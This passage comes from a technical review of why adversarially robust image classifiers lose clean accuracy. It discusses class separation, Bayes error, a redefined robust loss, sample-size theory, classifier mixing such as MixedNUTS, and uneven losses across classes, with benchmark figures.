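If the classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that picks the nearest class is perfectly accurate and robust to changes smaller than r, because an image moved by less than r is still within r of its own class and more than r from every other. For the CIFAR-10 training images, r is 0.106, over three times the usual limit on an attacker's changes. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off results from current training methods and is not inherent in the task.

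They acknowledge that they measured distances between the images in a dataset, not between all the images that could belong to each class. This is a serious limitation because the invented task of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test. In a sample of 60,000 points with 10,000 weak features, the closest two points with different labels would be about 4.4 apart, more than 100 times the perturbation budget of 0.04, because two lists of 10,000 random numbers nearly always differ greatly somewhere. By this measure the invented classes are far better separated than those of CIFAR-10, but no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust on them.

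The nearest-class classifier also requires a complete list of the possible members of each class. A test image can be far from all the training images with other labels and still be further from those with its own label, so a large separation between classes isn't enough to label new images correctly.

Other evidence suggests that the classes are closer than the distances between images imply. Tramèr and colleagues changed MNIST digits by at most 0.3 per pixel, and viewers gave about a quarter of them a new label, even though digits with different labels in Yang and colleagues' data were at least 0.737 apart. Bartoldson and colleagues judged that attacks of up to 8/255 per pixel changed about 7% of CIFAR-10 test images so much that their original labels no longer applied.

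*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) argues that overlap between classes limits certified accuracy. The Bayes error is the error rate of the best possible classifier, which still makes mistakes on inputs that could have either label. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) studies a similar limit under a weaker requirement that tolerates errors on a small share of the inputs around each image. A limit on robust accuracy does not by itself explain why a robust classifier would do worse on clean images.

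Robustness has been proven to require some loss of accuracy for one kind of artificial data, but not for photographs. The best reason to doubt that the loss is unavoidable there is that people recognise most photographs just as well after a change of 8/255. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score lower than the best models on some benchmarks, perhaps because the models use fragile features that people ignore.

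### A different definition of robust error

Some of the lost accuracy may come from how adversarial training defines its goal. Suppose two pictures, A and B, lie within the perturbation budget of each other. Both are a little ambiguous, so the correct probability of "cat" is 90% for A and 60% for B. A perfect classifier would give those probabilities. The usual robust error compares the classifier's answer for B with the correct answer for A, and its answer for A with the correct answer for B. Measured by KL divergence, the perfect classifier has an average error of 0.27. A classifier that gives both pictures 75% is wrong about both, but its error is only 0.06, so training favours it.

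Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, propose comparing each altered picture with its own correct probabilities:

usual robust error = the average over x of the largest KL(correct probabilities at x, classifier's probabilities at x′)

proposed error = the average over x of the largest KL(correct probabilities at x′, classifier's probabilities at x′)

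where x′ is any picture within the budget of x. The perfect classifier has a proposed error of zero, so accuracy and robustness no longer conflict.

Nobody knows the correct probabilities for real pictures. To avoid needing them, Pang and colleagues replace the KL divergence with a true distance and prove that the two errors then differ by at most a constant, which measures how much the correct probabilities vary within the budget. Once training has reduced the usual error below that constant, reducing it further increases the proposed error, which may help explain robust overfitting.

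In practice, they used the squared difference between the two lists of probabilities, because training with plain distances worked poorly. For a small CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES, clean accuracy rose from 81.5% to 83.8% and robust accuracy from 49.1% to 49.6%. With a large network and a million generated images, clean accuracy rose from 86.9% to 88.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 60.5% to 64.0% on CIFAR-100, while robust accuracy barely changed.

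The new loss may account for only part of the gain in clean accuracy. On a medium-sized network, clean accuracy was 86.0% with the earlier method, 86.6% with the new loss when β, the weight on robustness, was 6, and 87.9% when β was lowered to 4. All of these figures are well below the roughly 95% of an ordinary network.

The redefinition doesn't help in the task of Tsipras and colleagues, where the most likely label changes within the budget. A classifier that follows the weak features counts as perfectly robust under the proposed error, even though the attacker still gets the wrong answer they wanted. Pang and colleagues assume that the most likely label of a real picture stays the same within the budget, and they concede that some trade-off will remain when training data are limited.

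### How many examples robustness needs

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) models two classes as Gaussian clouds of points in d dimensions, centred at θ and −θ, with standard deviation σ in each dimension. The defender estimates the unknown θ by reversing the sign of the labeled examples from the second class, then averaging them with those from the first.

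Suppose d = 10,000, every entry of θ is 1 or −1, σ = 6, and the attacker may change each measurement by up to 0.25. With one training example, the classifier is about 99.7% accurate on clean inputs but only about 28% accurate under attack. With four, its accuracy under attack is about 97%.

One example gives a poor estimate of θ because the noise in each entry is about six times the entry's true size. These errors have random signs, so they mostly cancel when the classifier adds up 10,000 measurements of an ordinary input. An attacker who knows the estimate can shift every measurement against it, so that the errors add up.

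Schmidt and colleagues prove that the number of examples needed for robustness grows roughly as ε²√d, where d is the number of measurements, whatever learning method the defender uses. One example can still be enough for clean accuracy. With 100 million measurements and σ = 60, one example gives about 99.7% clean accuracy, but the averaging method needs more than about 150 to resist the same attack.

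Under this theorem, a defender with too few examples ends up with an accurate but fragile classifier, and one with enough examples gets a classifier that is both accurate and robust, so the theorem does not show that robust models lose clean accuracy. Experiments by Yang and colleagues suggest that the loss occurs because robust networks can fit clean training images but do not generalize well to new ones. A CIFAR-10 network they trained with TRADES labeled 98.9% of the unaltered training images correctly but only 84.5% of the test images, while an ordinary network scored 93.8% on the test images.

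Methods that help networks generalise reduced the loss of clean accuracy from robust training. On SVHN, Yang and colleagues added dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. One TRADES network's clean accuracy rose from 91.9% to 94.1%, and its robust accuracy rose from 54.4% to 62.4%. The ordinary network reached 96.7% clean accuracy with dropout, so the gap between the two shrank from 4.0 to 2.6 points. They measured robustness with 10 steps of PGD, a weaker test than AutoAttack.

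The amount of data needed for robustness also depends on the dataset. If every measurement is exactly 1 or −1, rounding the input removes any change smaller than 1, and robustness needs no extra examples. MNIST is close to this case, and Schmidt and colleagues found that a rounding step gave almost the best robustness then known against changes of 0.1. The same step made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy stopped improving at a much smaller training set size than robust accuracy did.

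Stutz and colleagues explain why more training data might help both accuracy and robustness. They suppose that real images lie on a manifold, a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel values. In a dataset of handwritten letters, for instance, some background pixels never vary, so an attack that changes them produces a picture that could not occur naturally. On computer-generated letters, where the manifold is known exactly, most attacks moved images off it in a nearly perpendicular direction. A classifier could change its answers for such images without affecting its accuracy on clean ones. The researchers trained networks on 250 to 40,000 images and concluded that, for a given network, more data improves clean accuracy without making robustness worse. Their images were small and simple, so the result may not hold for photographs with many possible labels.

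Tsipras and colleagues found that with few training images, adversarial training raised clean accuracy, especially on MNIST, and lowered it only when the training set grew. This seems to contradict the earlier result, but the two are compatible if ordinary training makes good use of data early and adversarial training continues to benefit for longer.

The strongest evidence that a shortage of data contributes to the trade-off comes from adversarial training with generated images. In 2020, the leading robust WideResNet-70-16, trained without generated images, had a clean accuracy 10 points below Bunzel's proxy figure of 95.3%. By 2023, the leading version, trained with 50 million generated images, was only 2 points below it. Training methods also improved between those years, so the added data may not explain all of the gain.

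### Combining an accurate classifier with a robust one

A developer can also run two networks, one accurate and one robust, and mix their probabilities:

mixed probability = (1 − α) × accurate network's probability + α × robust network's probability

Suppose α = 0.6 and a clean picture shows a dog. The accurate network gives "dog" 99%, while the robust one gives "dog" 45% and "cat" 55%. The mixture gives "dog" about 67%, so the accurate network corrects the robust one's error.

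Under attack, the accurate network may give "cat" 99%. If the robust network still gives "dog" 70% and "cat" 30%, the mixture gives "dog" only 42% and the attack succeeds. If the robust network gives "dog" 90%, the mixture gives it 54% and the attack fails. The mixture keeps the robust network's answer, whatever the accurate network outputs, if that answer leads by more than (1 − α)/α in the robust network, where α is the robust network's weight in the mixture. Here α is 0.6, so the required lead is 67 percentage points.

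*MixedNUTS* (2024) makes the robust network's predictions more confident by transforming its scores before mixing. In a simplified version, multiplying the scores by 2.6 turns a 70% probability into 90%, so the mixture now withstands the attack above. On the clean picture, the robust network's 45% for "dog" falls only to 37%, and the accurate network still determines the mixture's answer. The transformation hardly changes either network's own accuracy. It works because robust networks tend to be more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones.

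| Dataset | MixedNUTS, clean | MixedNUTS, robust | Most robust single network, clean | Most robust single network, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.2% | 69.7% | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 83.1% | 41.8% | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet | 81.5% | 58.5% | 78.8% | 62.1% |

The trade-off looks best on CIFAR-100, where the mixture gains 8 points of clean accuracy and loses 3 points of robust accuracy. Part of the gain comes from extra data, since the accurate networks were pretrained on large outside datasets. The system must also run both networks on every input. Mixing makes it easier to choose how much robustness to give up for accuracy, but it can't remove the trade-off in a task like the one Tsipras and colleagues invented, because their bound also applies to mixtures.

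### Losses that differ between classes

An average loss of clean accuracy can hide large differences between labels. On CIFAR-10, an average loss of 7.6 points could mean that every label loses 7.6 points, or that eight labels lose 2 points each while cats and dogs lose 30 each.

The survey *A.I. Robustness* (2022) describes studies in which adversarially trained models were more accurate and robust on some classes than on others. One group tried to correct this by giving some classes more weight during training, but overall performance fell. VanillaBench and RobustBench report only averages, so they don't show which classes lose accuracy when a model is made more robust.

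Yang and colleagues warn that the problem is worst for rare classes, because errors on a class with few test examples barely change overall accuracy. If 1% of a test set shows pedestrians in wheelchairs and a robust model misses half of them, its clean accuracy falls by only half a percentage point. They suggest requiring a robust model to maintain its accuracy on each class. A developer can check this by comparing the robust model with an ordinary network on each class, using both clean and attacked images.
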